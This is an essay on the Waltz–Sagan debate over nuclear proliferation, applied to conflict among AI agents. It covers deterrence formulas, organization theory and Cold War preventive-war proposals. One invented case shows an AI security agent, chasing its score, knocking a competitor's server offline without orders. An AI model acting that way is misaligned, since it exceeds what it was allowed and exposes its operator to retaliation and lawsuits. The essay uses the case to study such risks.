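# Rational deterrence or organizational failure: the Waltz–Sagan debate on nuclear proliferation as a precedent for AI agents

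## The debate and what it asks about AI agents

In the Waltz–Sagan debate, the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed over whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries makes war more or less likely. Waltz argued that it makes war less likely. He relied on rational deterrence theory, which holds that states refrain from attacking when the harm they expect from retaliation outweighs the expected gain. Sagan replied that military organizations run the weapons, and that their habits and interests can cause deterrence to fail. He drew on organization theory, which studies how routines, limited information and internal interests shape what large organizations do.

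A similar disagreement now applies to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue tasks over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. When such agents have opposed aims and can harm one another, one can ask, as Waltz and Sagan did about states, whether imperfect decision-makers will hold back.

### From a short paper to three editions of a book

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) responds to the fear, which Waltz thought most people shared, that each new nuclear state makes it more likely that someone will fire a weapon in anger or by accident. He counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and thought there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen. He preferred "spread" to "proliferation" because the great powers had multiplied their own warheads while the weapons reached new countries only slowly. The slow pace was part of his argument, because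 he thought rapid change of any kind can unsettle relations between states. *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) restates his position and describes nuclear weapons as "a tremendous force for peace".

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) dealt with organizations, accidents and nuclear weapons. In spring 1994 he extended the argument to proliferation in "The Perils of Proliferation", an article in *International Security*. Other scholars had already doubted that deterrence would hold in particular regions. Sagan revised the 1994 article as "More Will Be Worse", his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where he wrote that the discussion lacked a rival theory of the effects of proliferation in general.

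Waltz and Sagan then set out their cases together in a book for a general audience, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), with Waltz arguing that "more may be better" and Sagan that "more will be worse". That summer the journal *Security Studies* ran six review essays on the book, with a response by Sagan. The second edition, *A Debate Renewed*, took up India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defence. Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) dates it to 2002, though others cite it as 2003. It also lists two later exchanges, one in 2007 on a nuclear Iran, with the political scientist Richard Betts as a third participant, and one in 2010 on whether the world should aim for no nuclear weapons. The third edition (2012) covered both subjects. For it, Waltz and Sagan wrote a chapter on Iraq, North Korea and Iran with Mira Rapp-Hooper, and another on "nuclear zero", or complete disarmament.

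The debate was unsettled when Waltz died in 2013. Cimbala (2017), a political scientist at Penn State, still saw the main division as between those who think the spread of nuclear weapons is broadly compatible with stability and those who think it raises the risk of inadvertent war or deliberate attack. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, had argued in a 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk that the contest was unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. This slightly overstates what Waltz has to prove, since his claim was about likelihood and he wrote that nobody could rule out the use of nuclear weapons, but a single nuclear exchange would still badly damage his case.

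### Deterrence, second strikes and two reasons to attack first

Waltz used "deterrence" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where a strong army "deters" an invader. In his usage, a state can dissuade an attacker by defence, which makes the attack too hard to carry through, or by deterrence, which threatens a punishment that outweighs whatever the attack would win. France's Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications on the German border, was defence because it offered no means of punishing Germany. A purely deterrent force cannot stop an attack and can only retaliate.

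The condition for deterrence fits in one line. Let *G* be what an attacker expects to gain, *C* the damage that retaliation would do and *p* the attacker's estimate of the probability that retaliation comes. The attacker holds back when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the damage would be a thousand times the gain, any probability of a response above one in a thousand is enough to deter. This formula, which Waltz did not write himself, captures why he thought an uncertain response was sufficient and why he put so much weight on the size of the damage, *C*.

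Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. States seek it by hiding their weapons, moving them around, or building more than an enemy could find. A state without it may invite attack even if its arsenal is frightening, because an enemy that destroys the arsenal on the ground avoids retaliation.

States have two motives for striking first, and these call for different remedies. A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later. President Nasser of Egypt threatened such a war in 1960, warning that Egypt would attack if it were sure that Israel was building a bomb. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike, and the long-run balance of power hardly matters to that decision. If each side could destroy the other's forces in one surprise attack, each has a reason to go first even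 when neither wants war, because each fears that the other is reasoning the same way. Second-strike capability on both sides removes that reason, since striking first no longer prevents retaliation. But it cannot protect a state that has not yet built its weapons, which is when a rival is tempted to start a preventive war.

### What stable deterrence requires

Sagan organizes the whole dispute around three operational requirements:

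1. There must be no preventive war during the transition, when one state has nuclear weapons and its rival is still building them.
2. Both states must be able to inflict unacceptable damage, and enough of each force must survive a first strike to retaliate.
3. The arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Waltz's own list of conditions, from 1981, differs slightly from Sagan's. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack; its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm; and the weapons must not be open to accidental or unauthorized use. He discussed preventive war separately. Sagan's list does not include the false-alarm condition as its own item. That condition matters because it connects survival to accidents, since a faulty sensor can set off a force that can save itself only by firing quickly.

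Waltz and Sagan largely agree on what deterrence requires, but they disagree about whether new nuclear states will meet those requirements. Optimists expect them to because doing so is plainly in their interest. Sagan calls this "a very problematic belief".

Both Waltz and Sagan denied that their debate was about whether rulers are sane. Waltz's argument required only that rulers be "sensitive to costs", and he wrote that nuclear peace depends on their aversion to catastrophic risk, whether or not they are otherwise rational. Sagan distinguished his argument from the psychological criticism of deterrence, which holds that some leaders lack the intelligence or emotional stability to make it work. He granted that leaders intend to act rationally but questioned whether they can, because they depend on subordinates to report information, prepare options, and carry out orders.

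### Agents, systems, companies and states

A programmer might give an AI agent a fault report. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, looks at the failures and tries again, and a person may see only the result. A multi-agent system is several AI agents that act on one another or on a shared environment. The agents may be rivals, such as two firms' purchasing agents haggling over a price, or a team, in which one agent divides a job and passes the pieces to others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, examines the dangers of such systems.

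Conflict among such systems can take forms other than war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the term "cooperation failures" for costly outcomes that include destructive conflict, coercion, and situations in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It is a research agenda that poses questions and reports no experiments, and it concerns AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. But it draws on the same international relations literature as the nuclear debate, and the actors it considers include AI systems, the people who oversee them, AI laboratories and states.

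The nuclear precedent can apply to one AI agent facing another, to a group of agents working as one system, to the company that runs them, or to the state where that company is based. Anyone applying a nuclear lesson needs to distinguish between these kinds of actor first.

An invented case shows why the choice matters. A shipping company runs forty agents as one system to guard its network, and scores each agent on the number of intrusions it stops. One agent detects odd traffic from a competitor's server and knocks the server offline. The agent did well by its score, but the system did badly, because its purpose was to keep the company trading and the competitor's agents may now retaliate. The company also faces a lawsuit over an attack that no employee ordered. If the competitor runs a port abroad, the government there may wonder whether a foreign state was behind the attack, and act against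 that state. Whether "the actor" was rational depends on which actor is meant. The agent was rational by the only measure it had, the company was not, and the foreign government may act rationally on a false belief.

Sagan made the same observation about armed forces. He wrote that a military command may act fairly rationally to protect its own power, size and autonomy without serving the military as a whole, "much less the national interests of the state". Waltz thought it was a mistake to infer how a state behaves abroad from its internal characteristics, because competition with other states constrains all of them. Much of the nuclear debate is therefore about whether organizations within states or competition between states better explains what states do.

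A system can also behave more sensibly than an agent within it. For example, another agent may check the output of an agent that often blunders, and a person may have to approve anything it does that touches an outside network. Sagan's argument allows for this, since he exempts militaries under strong civilian control with effective checks and balances. Even a single agent may not act as a unified decision-maker. Clifton warns that some AI systems may make decisions through a complex network of heuristics that no neat set of preferences captures, and that the same may be true of systems with humans in the loop.

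Much of the published work that applies nuclear lessons to AI concerns governments, companies and international bodies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. These works treat deterrence mainly as a relation between rival powers. In one proposal she describes, by Hendrycks and colleagues, states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Hatz searched for works with recommendations on AI governance or risk reduction, so her search may well have missed a technical study of how two agents treat each other. Still, Waltz and Sagan wrote about states, and applying their terms to single agents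 or teams of agents is a reconstruction unless a named work has already made the argument.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes several ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence between states, including autonomous weapons, better intelligence on the location of warheads and submarines, and AI-assisted military decisions. This is related to but separate from the question of conflict among AI agents, which need not involve nuclear weapons.

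Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private firms do much of the work on it. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without close similarity because it supplies concepts for describing strategic situations, warns of policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That answer justifies using the terms defined above. But the Cold War can help predict whether AI agents will fight only if they resemble nuclear states in the respects that mattered for deterrence, such as having something to lose, being able to retaliate, and knowing who struck them.

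The question is whether imperfect rationality makes conflict between AI systems more or less likely, and which side of the nuclear debate helps to answer it. If Waltz is right, even crude decision-makers can keep the peace as long as the harm from fighting would be large and obvious to them. If Sagan is right, capable and well-meaning decision-makers can still stumble into a fight because of how their work is organized. Both could be right about AI at different levels. Two agents might reliably deter each other while the systems they belong to do not.

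## Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons make states cautious

Waltz credited the long peace among the great powers after 1945 to two changes. The world had divided between two superpowers, which left little doubt about who threatened whom, and nuclear weapons had made war more destructive. His case for welcoming more nuclear states rests mainly on the effect of the weapons. He made this case at length in the 1981 paper *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* and reused much of its wording in his book with Sagan.

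### Security without a world government

No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own security, which Waltz called "self-help". In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he treated power as a means, and thought a state runs risks when it has too much as well as too little. He did not assume that states want to dominate one another, whereas Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of an earlier generation, thought that a rational statesman always strives for more power. If states mainly want to be safe, a weapon that makes them safe within their own borders removes a reason to fight.

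A country with a nuclear deterrent has less need to conquer its neighbours for protection, because its power to punish an invader does not depend on how much land it holds. Germany before 1914 had no such deterrent. It had enemies on two sides and planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilize. Even if Germany had wanted only security, it would have had reason to plan this way.

Waltz accepted that nuclear weapons would make war more likely if they made conquest or blackmail easier, but he thought they were poor tools for both. President Eisenhower's nuclear threats in 1953 may have helped end the Korean War, but escalation was plausible because the United States had already sent troops and taken losses there. Nobody would believe an Arab state that threatened to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank, since carrying out the threat would endanger that state. Even a nuclear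 attack on a country without nuclear weapons is risky for the attacker, who cannot know how other nuclear powers will react.

### Why conventional war tempts states

Waltz argued that even sane leaders risk war with conventional weapons because they expect any defeat to be distant and bearable. Britain and France entered the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 hastily and with little information, expecting an easy victory over Russia. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they believed their forces were evenly matched. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 could succeed only through a series of unlikely events, in which Germany defeated the Soviet Union and the Americans then tired of fighting and accepted a compromise in Asia.

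Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make governments cautious because war then puts the country's survival in doubt, not just victory. He asked, "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Nuclear damage is also much easier to forecast than the outcome of a conventional campaign, which people often get wrong because they have to compare armies, allies and morale. An enemy that can deliver ten warheads can wreck at least ten cities, and whether the number is two or ten hardly affects the decision to fight.

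Waltz compared his view with Norman Angell's. In Waltz's summary, Angell argued early in the twentieth century that wars could not occur because they would not be profitable. But some conventional wars were profitable. Germans founded a state by fighting three short wars, and in the last they took Alsace and Lorraine from France. Waltz thought Angell's claim became persuasive only when possible losses overwhelmed any possible gain.

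### The deterrence threshold as a formula

Waltz wrote no formula, but a reconstruction of his reasoning shows how much error it can absorb. Suppose that an attacker gains *G* if the victim does not retaliate and loses *L* if it does, and that the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at *q*. The simpler condition in the previous section let the attacker keep its gain after retaliation, whereas here retaliation wipes the gain out. Attack pays only if

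(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*.

Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *G* > *q* × (*G* + *L*), so deterrence holds once

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the attacker's gain is 1. If the loss is 2, as in a painful conventional defeat, the attacker holds back only if it thinks retaliation is more than one-third likely. If the loss is 100, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose the attacker believes the probability of retaliation is 4 percent when it is actually 20 percent.

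| Loss *L*, when the gain is 1 | Threshold for *q* | Attacker who correctly believes 20% | Attacker who wrongly believes 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | attacks | attacks |
| 10 | 9% | holds back | attacks |
| 100 | 1% | holds back | holds back |

When the loss is 10, the fivefold error causes a war that an accurate estimate would have prevented. The same error makes no difference when the loss is 100, because the attacker still calculates an expected gain of 0.96 and an expected loss of 4. The attacker would have to underestimate the danger about twentyfold for an attack to look worthwhile. Errors about the damage also matter little, since mistaking a loss of 100 for a loss of 50 raises the threshold only from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

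Waltz would probably have found even this too precise. He approvingly quoted the political scientist Patrick Morgan, who wrote that trying to "compute" the cost of a nuclear war misses the point. Waltz thought states hold back because they cannot know how much damage they will suffer. The formula is compatible with that view because it shows why a leader can reach the right answer without doing the calculation.

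It also shows two ways deterrence can fail however large the loss. If the attacker is certain it will escape retaliation, *q* is zero and no loss is large enough to deter it. If the attacker expects a disaster unless it strikes, avoiding that disaster counts as part of the gain. With a gain of 50 and a loss of 100, the threshold rises back to one-third.

Waltz thought that neither situation was likely to arise. An attacker could not be sure of destroying every enemy warhead, or of staying anonymous if it struck in secret. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had imagined desperate Soviet leaders striking first to save a failing regime. Waltz replied that Wohlstetter had not explained how a nuclear attack on a superior enemy would save it. He added that other countries would take care not to provoke a nuclear power in such trouble. This assumes they can tell how desperate the regime is.

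Critics also worried about *q* because a victim gains nothing by destroying the enemy's cities after an attack and may provoke further strikes, so an aggressor might expect a sensible victim to do nothing. Waltz thought the critics should have focused on the aggressor, which would have to stake its own cities on the victim's restraint. In his view, believing that retaliation may come is enough to deter it. He cited the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", which works because nobody can be sure that the other side will behave rationally.

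Waltz thought this protection had limits. He expected defenders to value their own territory more than attackers value taking it, which makes the threat of retaliation more credible. The threat is less credible when ownership is disputed. For example, he thought Arab states might attack the lands Israel had occupied even if Israel admitted to having nuclear weapons.

### Sensitive to costs

The phrase "sensitive to costs" comes from the strategist Shai Feldman, who argued that Arab leaders, like other rulers, avoid inordinate risks because they care what they might lose, not because they make intricate calculations. As Sagan notes in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz acknowledged elsewhere that one can call this "an assumption of rationality" for convenience. The assumption is very weak, since a leader who holds false beliefs, wants inconsistent things and judges most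 matters badly can still satisfy it by avoiding actions that risk an enormous loss.

Waltz's examples were rulers whom Western writers often called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. In July 1977 Libya and Egypt raided each other with commandos and aircraft, and Egypt twice struck a Libyan airbase in force. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, kept the fighting limited and let other Arab leaders mediate. Waltz wrote, "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule." He pointed out that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities and more than a quarter of Syria's in three, and asked what government would risk losing so many people so suddenly.

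Waltz thought that fear of "irrational" governments was often condescension. Westerners who wrote anxiously about third-world countries with the bomb seemed to him to regard their people as "lesser breeds without the law", a phrase from Rudyard Kipling's imperial verse. He complained that these writers substituted speculation for evidence. They had also worried about a nuclear China, which then behaved cautiously. He saw the same pattern in the Soviet Union and argued that states that are radical at home seldom stay radical abroad for long.

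Hitler is a harder case for Waltz's argument. Waltz argued that Hitler calculated realistically between the occupation of the Rhineland in 1936 and the invasion of Poland in 1939, and that a threat of mass death in Germany would almost surely have stopped him in those years. He could easily believe that a defeated Hitler would have ordered nuclear strikes on his enemies in 1945. But he doubted that anyone would have obeyed, since Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early that year and nobody acted on the order. He also thought that no country would push a nuclear state to total defeat.

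These examples support a narrower claim than Waltz needed. Amin and Qaddafi grew careful when foreign powers threatened their hold on office, and neither faced a nuclear threat. A ruler who expects to lose office whatever happens may weigh the destruction of the country differently.

### Why a few warheads are enough

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, variously defined "unacceptable damage" to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a fourth of its population and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called such estimates "absurdly high". He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive to fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. According to this idea, called minimum deterrence, a small force that can survive an attack deters as well as a large one.

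Waltz thought that weak states could deter strong ones in the same way. In 1979, Justin Galen, writing under a pen name, doubted that China could deter the Soviet Union. Galen credited China with 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and suggested that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz answered that "virtually all" would not be enough for Soviet leaders, since a few missiles might still reach Soviet cities. He made the same argument about Cuba in 1962, when the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles there but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

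Waltz also argued that states could easily protect their nuclear weapons from attack, because the weapons are small, light and portable. He asked why states could not hide bombs if everyone believed that terrorists could. A poor country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals assume that it had more.

If a small force is enough to deter an attack, an arms race has little point. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its range and firepower made older battleships obsolete, because battleships had to fight one another. Missiles do not fight other missiles, so an old missile remains useful despite a rival's newer model as long as it can survive an attack and reach a city. The United States had about 9,850 strategic warheads in 1978. Waltz cited an estimate that about 6,400 would survive the most effective attack the Soviet Union could launch in the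 mid-1980s, and another that 1,000 warheads on submarines could destroy about 75 percent of Soviet industrial targets.

Forsyth (2012) observes in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that most nuclear states have kept their arsenals fairly small. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz argued that no country can build a conventional defence against the United States, so only nuclear weapons can dissuade it from imposing its will. Merry notes in *A TNI Classic* that Waltz's last major article, in 2012, applied the same logic to Iran.

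### Careful owners and a slow spread

Waltz expected new nuclear states to guard their weapons because carelessness could bring retaliation. "They have every incentive to do so," he wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, and he gave the same answer to worries about accidents. He thought a small arsenal is easier to control than a superpower's, and that a country needs skilled scientists and engineers to run one.

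Waltz also doubted that unstable governments would often build nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme takes many years and their leaders are preoccupied with staying in power from week to week. Soldiers who want power at home prefer troops and squadrons, which are more useful in a coup. If a nuclear state did fall into civil conflict, Waltz could not see what target a faction would choose for its warheads, although he admitted that one side might fire at the other's stronghold. He also thought that generals might be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like.

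Waltz's argument depends on nuclear weapons spreading gradually. He preferred a slow spread to either a rapid one or none at all. He argued that a slow spread would give states time to learn to live with the weapons and understand the limits they impose. Stopping the spread would leave some countries in ruinous conventional arms races, and he thought a bomb might spare Pakistan such a race with India. But he did not want the United States to hand out nuclear weapons for the sake of peace, which he said would replace one extreme policy with another.

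Waltz believed that nuclear weapons would keep spreading slowly without much effort to prevent it. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that ten countries might be able to deploy them by 1970 and fifteen to twenty by 1975. Decades later, in *Waltz Responds*, Waltz counted only nine nuclear states, and credited this to most countries feeling safe enough without the bomb rather than to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If he was wrong about the cause, relaxing opposition to new nuclear states, as he proposed, might produce the rapid spread he wanted to avoid. He replied that the United States had helped Britain and tolerated Israel's weapons without setting off a rush by other countries to get the bomb.

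### When neither side means to start a war

In the formula, one state decides whether to attack and another may retaliate. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the book's second edition in The National Interest, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that wars often do not begin that way. In 1939 neither Hitler nor Britain wanted war with the other, but they fought over Poland because each refused to give way and hoped the other would. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, but Russia had ordered general mobilization a few days earlier, knowing that this made war virtually inevitable. Trachtenberg asked which of these states would have held back if all of them had had nuclear weapons.

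Trachtenberg then imagined two nuclear states in a dispute, each fearing escalation and knowing that the other fears it too. A government that believed Waltz would expect its opponent to yield on anything short of a vital interest, so it could make threats at little apparent risk. If both governments believed him, both would refuse to yield. The outcome would then depend on which side was more willing to run risks, and no longer on the balance of forces. Schelling had called such disputes "contests in risk-taking". They reward a reputation for toughness, and Trachtenberg saw no natural point at which they stop.

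The reconstructed formula allows for this danger. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 100, a state will not launch an attack that carries a 4 percent risk of retaliation, but it will take any smaller step that it thinks carries a risk below 1 percent. If the gain is 20 instead, it will accept a risk of up to 20/120, or about 17 percent. Two governments that are sensitive to losses can therefore move towards war through steps that each thinks worth taking, and neither controls the total risk, because that depends on what the other does next.

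Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons lead rivals to work out whose interests are vital rather than fight over the question, and that the side with more at stake will usually prevail. This argument is more convincing for a country's own territory than for a place such as Berlin, where both superpowers had a great deal at stake.

Trachtenberg also disputed Waltz's claim that the United States had to rule out an attack on Cuba in 1962 because it could not accept retaliation from any missiles that survived. According to Trachtenberg, American leaders knew when the crisis began that it could lead to general war. He argued that they would probably have invaded at the end of October without a settlement, even though they believed that some of the missiles would be operational by then. This counts against Waltz's claim that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero",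 but less so against the milder claim that nuclear weapons made leaders careful.

Soviet conduct after 1949 is harder to reconcile with Waltz's view that possessing nuclear weapons itself makes a state cautious. Trachtenberg pointed out that Soviet policy hardened soon after the country broke the American nuclear monopoly. But this is one case, and the Korean War was also raising tension at the time.

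They also disagreed about what would follow if deterrence failed. Waltz expected a few well-chosen nuclear strikes to sober everyone and bring rapid de-escalation, not Armageddon. Trachtenberg thought the country under attack was just as likely to strike back. He noted that Eisenhower had said privately that in a nuclear war the United States "could not stop" short of destroying its enemy. Trachtenberg believed that American nuclear superiority had kept the earlier Cold War from becoming an equal contest of nerve, and that political understandings between the superpowers steadied it from late 1963.

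He thought Sagan had conceded too much. If nuclear weapons are dangerous only because organizations manage them badly, a world of well-managed arsenals would be as peaceful as Waltz claimed.

### Why the superpowers built so many

The size of the superpowers' arsenals is a problem for Waltz's own theory. If a handful of survivable warheads is enough to deter an attack, the United States and the Soviet Union should have stopped building them far sooner. Waltz blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" about deterrence and said the explanation lay inside the two countries. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan asked why, if fuzzy thinking can make a state spend billions on weapons it does not need, it could not also lead a military to build a force too weak to survive an attack.

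A defender of Waltz could reply that a state sensitive to costs should err on the side of excess, because too many weapons waste money but leave deterrence intact, while too few survivable ones put the country in danger. But Waltz also argued that economic pressure would keep new nuclear states' forces modest, which leaves them less room for error. His explanation of the superpowers' behaviour also implies that domestic confusion can override a state's interests for decades, even in nuclear policy, where he thought those interests were easiest to see. The small arsenals that Forsyth describes do not settle the question either, because a small force deters only if enough of it would survive a first strike.

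## Sagan's argument that organizations undermine deterrence

Waltz thought the superpowers built surplus warheads for reasons internal to the two countries. Sagan looked for those reasons in their armed forces. He argued that militaries behave like other large organizations, and that this can leave a country with many weapons that are vulnerable to attack, or with generals who press for a war the country does not need.

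### Two ideas from organization theory

In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan took two ideas from organization theory. The first is bounded rationality, which means that people pursue goals with limited information, attention and ability to calculate. No commander can work out every action of thousands of people, so officers write standard procedures, and their subordinates follow them even when they do not suit the situation. Staff often "satisfice", accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. They search for information where their past experience, recent training and current duties direct them, and so miss dangers elsewhere. They also fall into goal displacement, pursuing a narrow measure of success instead of the purpose behind it.

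The other idea is that an organization contains groups with conflicting aims, and its policy results from the contest among them. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that sales and production staff conflict in every firm because of how firms divide the work, not because of anyone's character. In an armed force, weapon crews have different interests from their commanders, as do field units from headquarters.

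Sagan argues that deterrence can fail even if every officer is sane, able and honest. Replacing an officer would probably not change the advice, because the successor would have the same training, duties and budget. Replacing an unstable leader, by contrast, would address the concern of deterrence's psychological critics. Sagan's claim is also easier to check against the historical record than theirs, because it implies that people's views depend on the posts they hold.

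Sagan took much of his evidence from the United States, partly because more information about its nuclear operations is available. He also thought it should be a hard case for his argument, because its officers are highly professional and its civilian control is strong. If the problems arose there, he expected them to be worse in other countries. But some of the American problems may have come from the size of the country's nuclear organization, which was far larger than a new nuclear state's is likely to be.

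### Why officers may favour preventive war

Waltz divided the period when a state might be tempted to launch a preventive attack into two stages. In the first, the rival clearly has no bomb, so the attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation. But unless the attack destroys the rival's entire potential to build one, the attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country, and Waltz thought either would be "forbiddingly difficult". In the second, the rival may have a few bombs, and Waltz thought even that possibility would stop a rational leader from risking nuclear retaliation.

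Waltz also denied that officers are more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan granted that this may be true of military intervention in general. He made an exception for preventive war, and gave five reasons why officers would view it more favourably than civilians do:

1. The profession attracts people who expect war, and their training strengthens the expectation. If war is bound to come, it is better to fight while the enemy is weak.
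2. Officers learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, so the diplomatic, moral and domestic costs of an attack count for less with them.
3. They prefer offensive and decisive operations, which let them carry out their own plans at a time of their choosing and force the enemy to react.
4. They plan in small steps, concentrating on the coming campaign and neglecting the problems that would follow it.
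5. They regard the postwar world as the politicians' job.

Some of these overlap. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) reduced them to three: a belief that war is inevitable, a preference for the offensive, and little attention to political costs.

A simple comparison, which Sagan did not write himself, shows how these habits work. Let *N* be the cost of fighting now, *F* the cost of fighting later against a stronger enemy, and *w* the probability that war will come later if nobody attacks now. Preventive war looks worthwhile when

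*N* < *w* × *F*.

Suppose that *F* is 100 and *N* is 60, made up of 20 in military losses and 40 in political harm from occupying the enemy's country, losing allies and answering to voters. A civilian who puts *w* at 0.3 compares 60 with 30 and holds back. An officer who accepts the same *F* and *N* but puts *w* at 0.9 compares 60 with 90 and favours war. An officer who agrees that *w* is 0.3 but counts only the military losses also favours war, because 20 is less than 30. With these numbers, either habit alone is enough to make an officer favour war.

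The comparison also helps show where Sagan and Waltz disagree. Waltz expected a few enemy bombs to end the temptation to wage preventive war, because they raise *N*. But someone considering preventive war compares fighting now with a worse war later, not with peace. If *F* is the destruction of the country, an officer who is sure that war is coming may accept a very large *N* to avoid that destruction.

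### What American officers advised

In crises of the early Cold War, American officers and civilians mostly agreed about using nuclear weapons. After China entered the Korean War in late November 1950, for example, President Truman's senior military and civilian advisers recommended against using atomic bombs in Korea. The sharp differences Sagan describes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* were over preventive war.

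The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, raised the idea of preventive war in a top-secret report of September 1945. They wrote that a misguided wish to avoid looking aggressive must not lead the country to let an enemy strike first. Truman rejected preventive war, largely on moral and domestic political grounds, and in a 1950 broadcast he called it the weapon of dictators.

In April 1950, NSC-68, a policy paper for the National Security Council, argued against preventive war. It said that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the remaining Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, as would the country's allies. The paper made an exception for a counter-attack against an attack that was already on its way or about to be launched, which is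 closer to pre-emption than to preventive war.

Some officers kept arguing for preventive war. Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter in September 1950, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." Truman dismissed him. Other generals, including Curtis LeMay and Hoyt Vandenberg, privately expressed sympathy for the idea, and official air force manuals continued to support it.

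The argument for preventive war returned under President Eisenhower. Project Control, an Air War College study produced in 1953 and 1954, proposed taking control of Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. The study was received enthusiastically at a briefing for Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but State Department officials complained that it was just another version of preventive war. In mid-1954 Eisenhower was briefed on a report by a Joint Chiefs study group. According to a memorandum of the time, the group clearly favoured starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the American mainland.

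General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, made the most extreme argument in "The Coming National Crisis", a memorandum to the Joint Chiefs dated 21 August 1953. He expected the crisis to arrive when the Soviet Union had so many nuclear weapons that the American military could no longer ensure the nation's survival. Americans would then have entrusted their lives "to the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". Twining wanted the country to make its decision before that point if measures short of general war had failed. Sagan's 2001 article describes this as recommending a preventive attack. The passage he quotes in his earlier chapter is slightly more guarded, because in it Twining asks the military to prepare to support decisions that "might involve general war".

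Waltz expected leaders to fear nuclear destruction and therefore hold back. Twining was as afraid as Waltz expected, but his fear led him to consider fighting before the danger grew.

By November 1954 the Joint Chiefs had toned down the argument. Radford acknowledged to the National Security Council that official policy prohibited preventive war, but he predicted a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States only reacted to Communist moves. He added that the Chiefs could "guarantee" success in a nuclear war only if it came "prior to Soviet achievement of atomic plenty".

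Eisenhower's objections to preventive war were practical, not moral. He doubted that war was inevitable, because American nuclear weapons might deter the Soviet Union, and he hoped that containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion, would eventually lead to the Soviet system's overthrow from within. He also thought that his generals had left out many of the harmful consequences. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" According to Sagan's 2001 article, he expected even a successful nuclear strike to lead to a long conventional war, which the United States would win but which would leave it with a dictatorial government, an isolationist public and vast territories that it was not ready to occupy.

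Sagan's evidence is that senior U.S. officers were still arguing for a preventive war years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, by which time, on Waltz's view, the risk of retaliation should have ended the discussion. Sagan did not claim that the United States came close to launching such a war. But retaliation also plays little part in his explanation of why the two presidents refused, which is a difficulty for Waltz's view.

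However, Eisenhower had been a soldier for most of his life, so the selection and training that Sagan describes should have shaped him too. His refusal fits better with the idea that people give the advice their current job calls for. As president, he, unlike Twining, would have had to govern what was left of the Soviet Union.

### Attack plans against China and India

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Joint Chiefs thought a conventional strike on the nuclear sites was feasible, but also recommended considering nuclear weapons. Senior State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious even with a bomb, and feared that an attack would damage America's reputation abroad. Members of the Kennedy and Johnson administrations nevertheless asked the Soviet Union to join an attack or at least accept one. When Moscow refused,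 they worried that it might retaliate if the United States attacked China, which was a key reason they gave up the idea.

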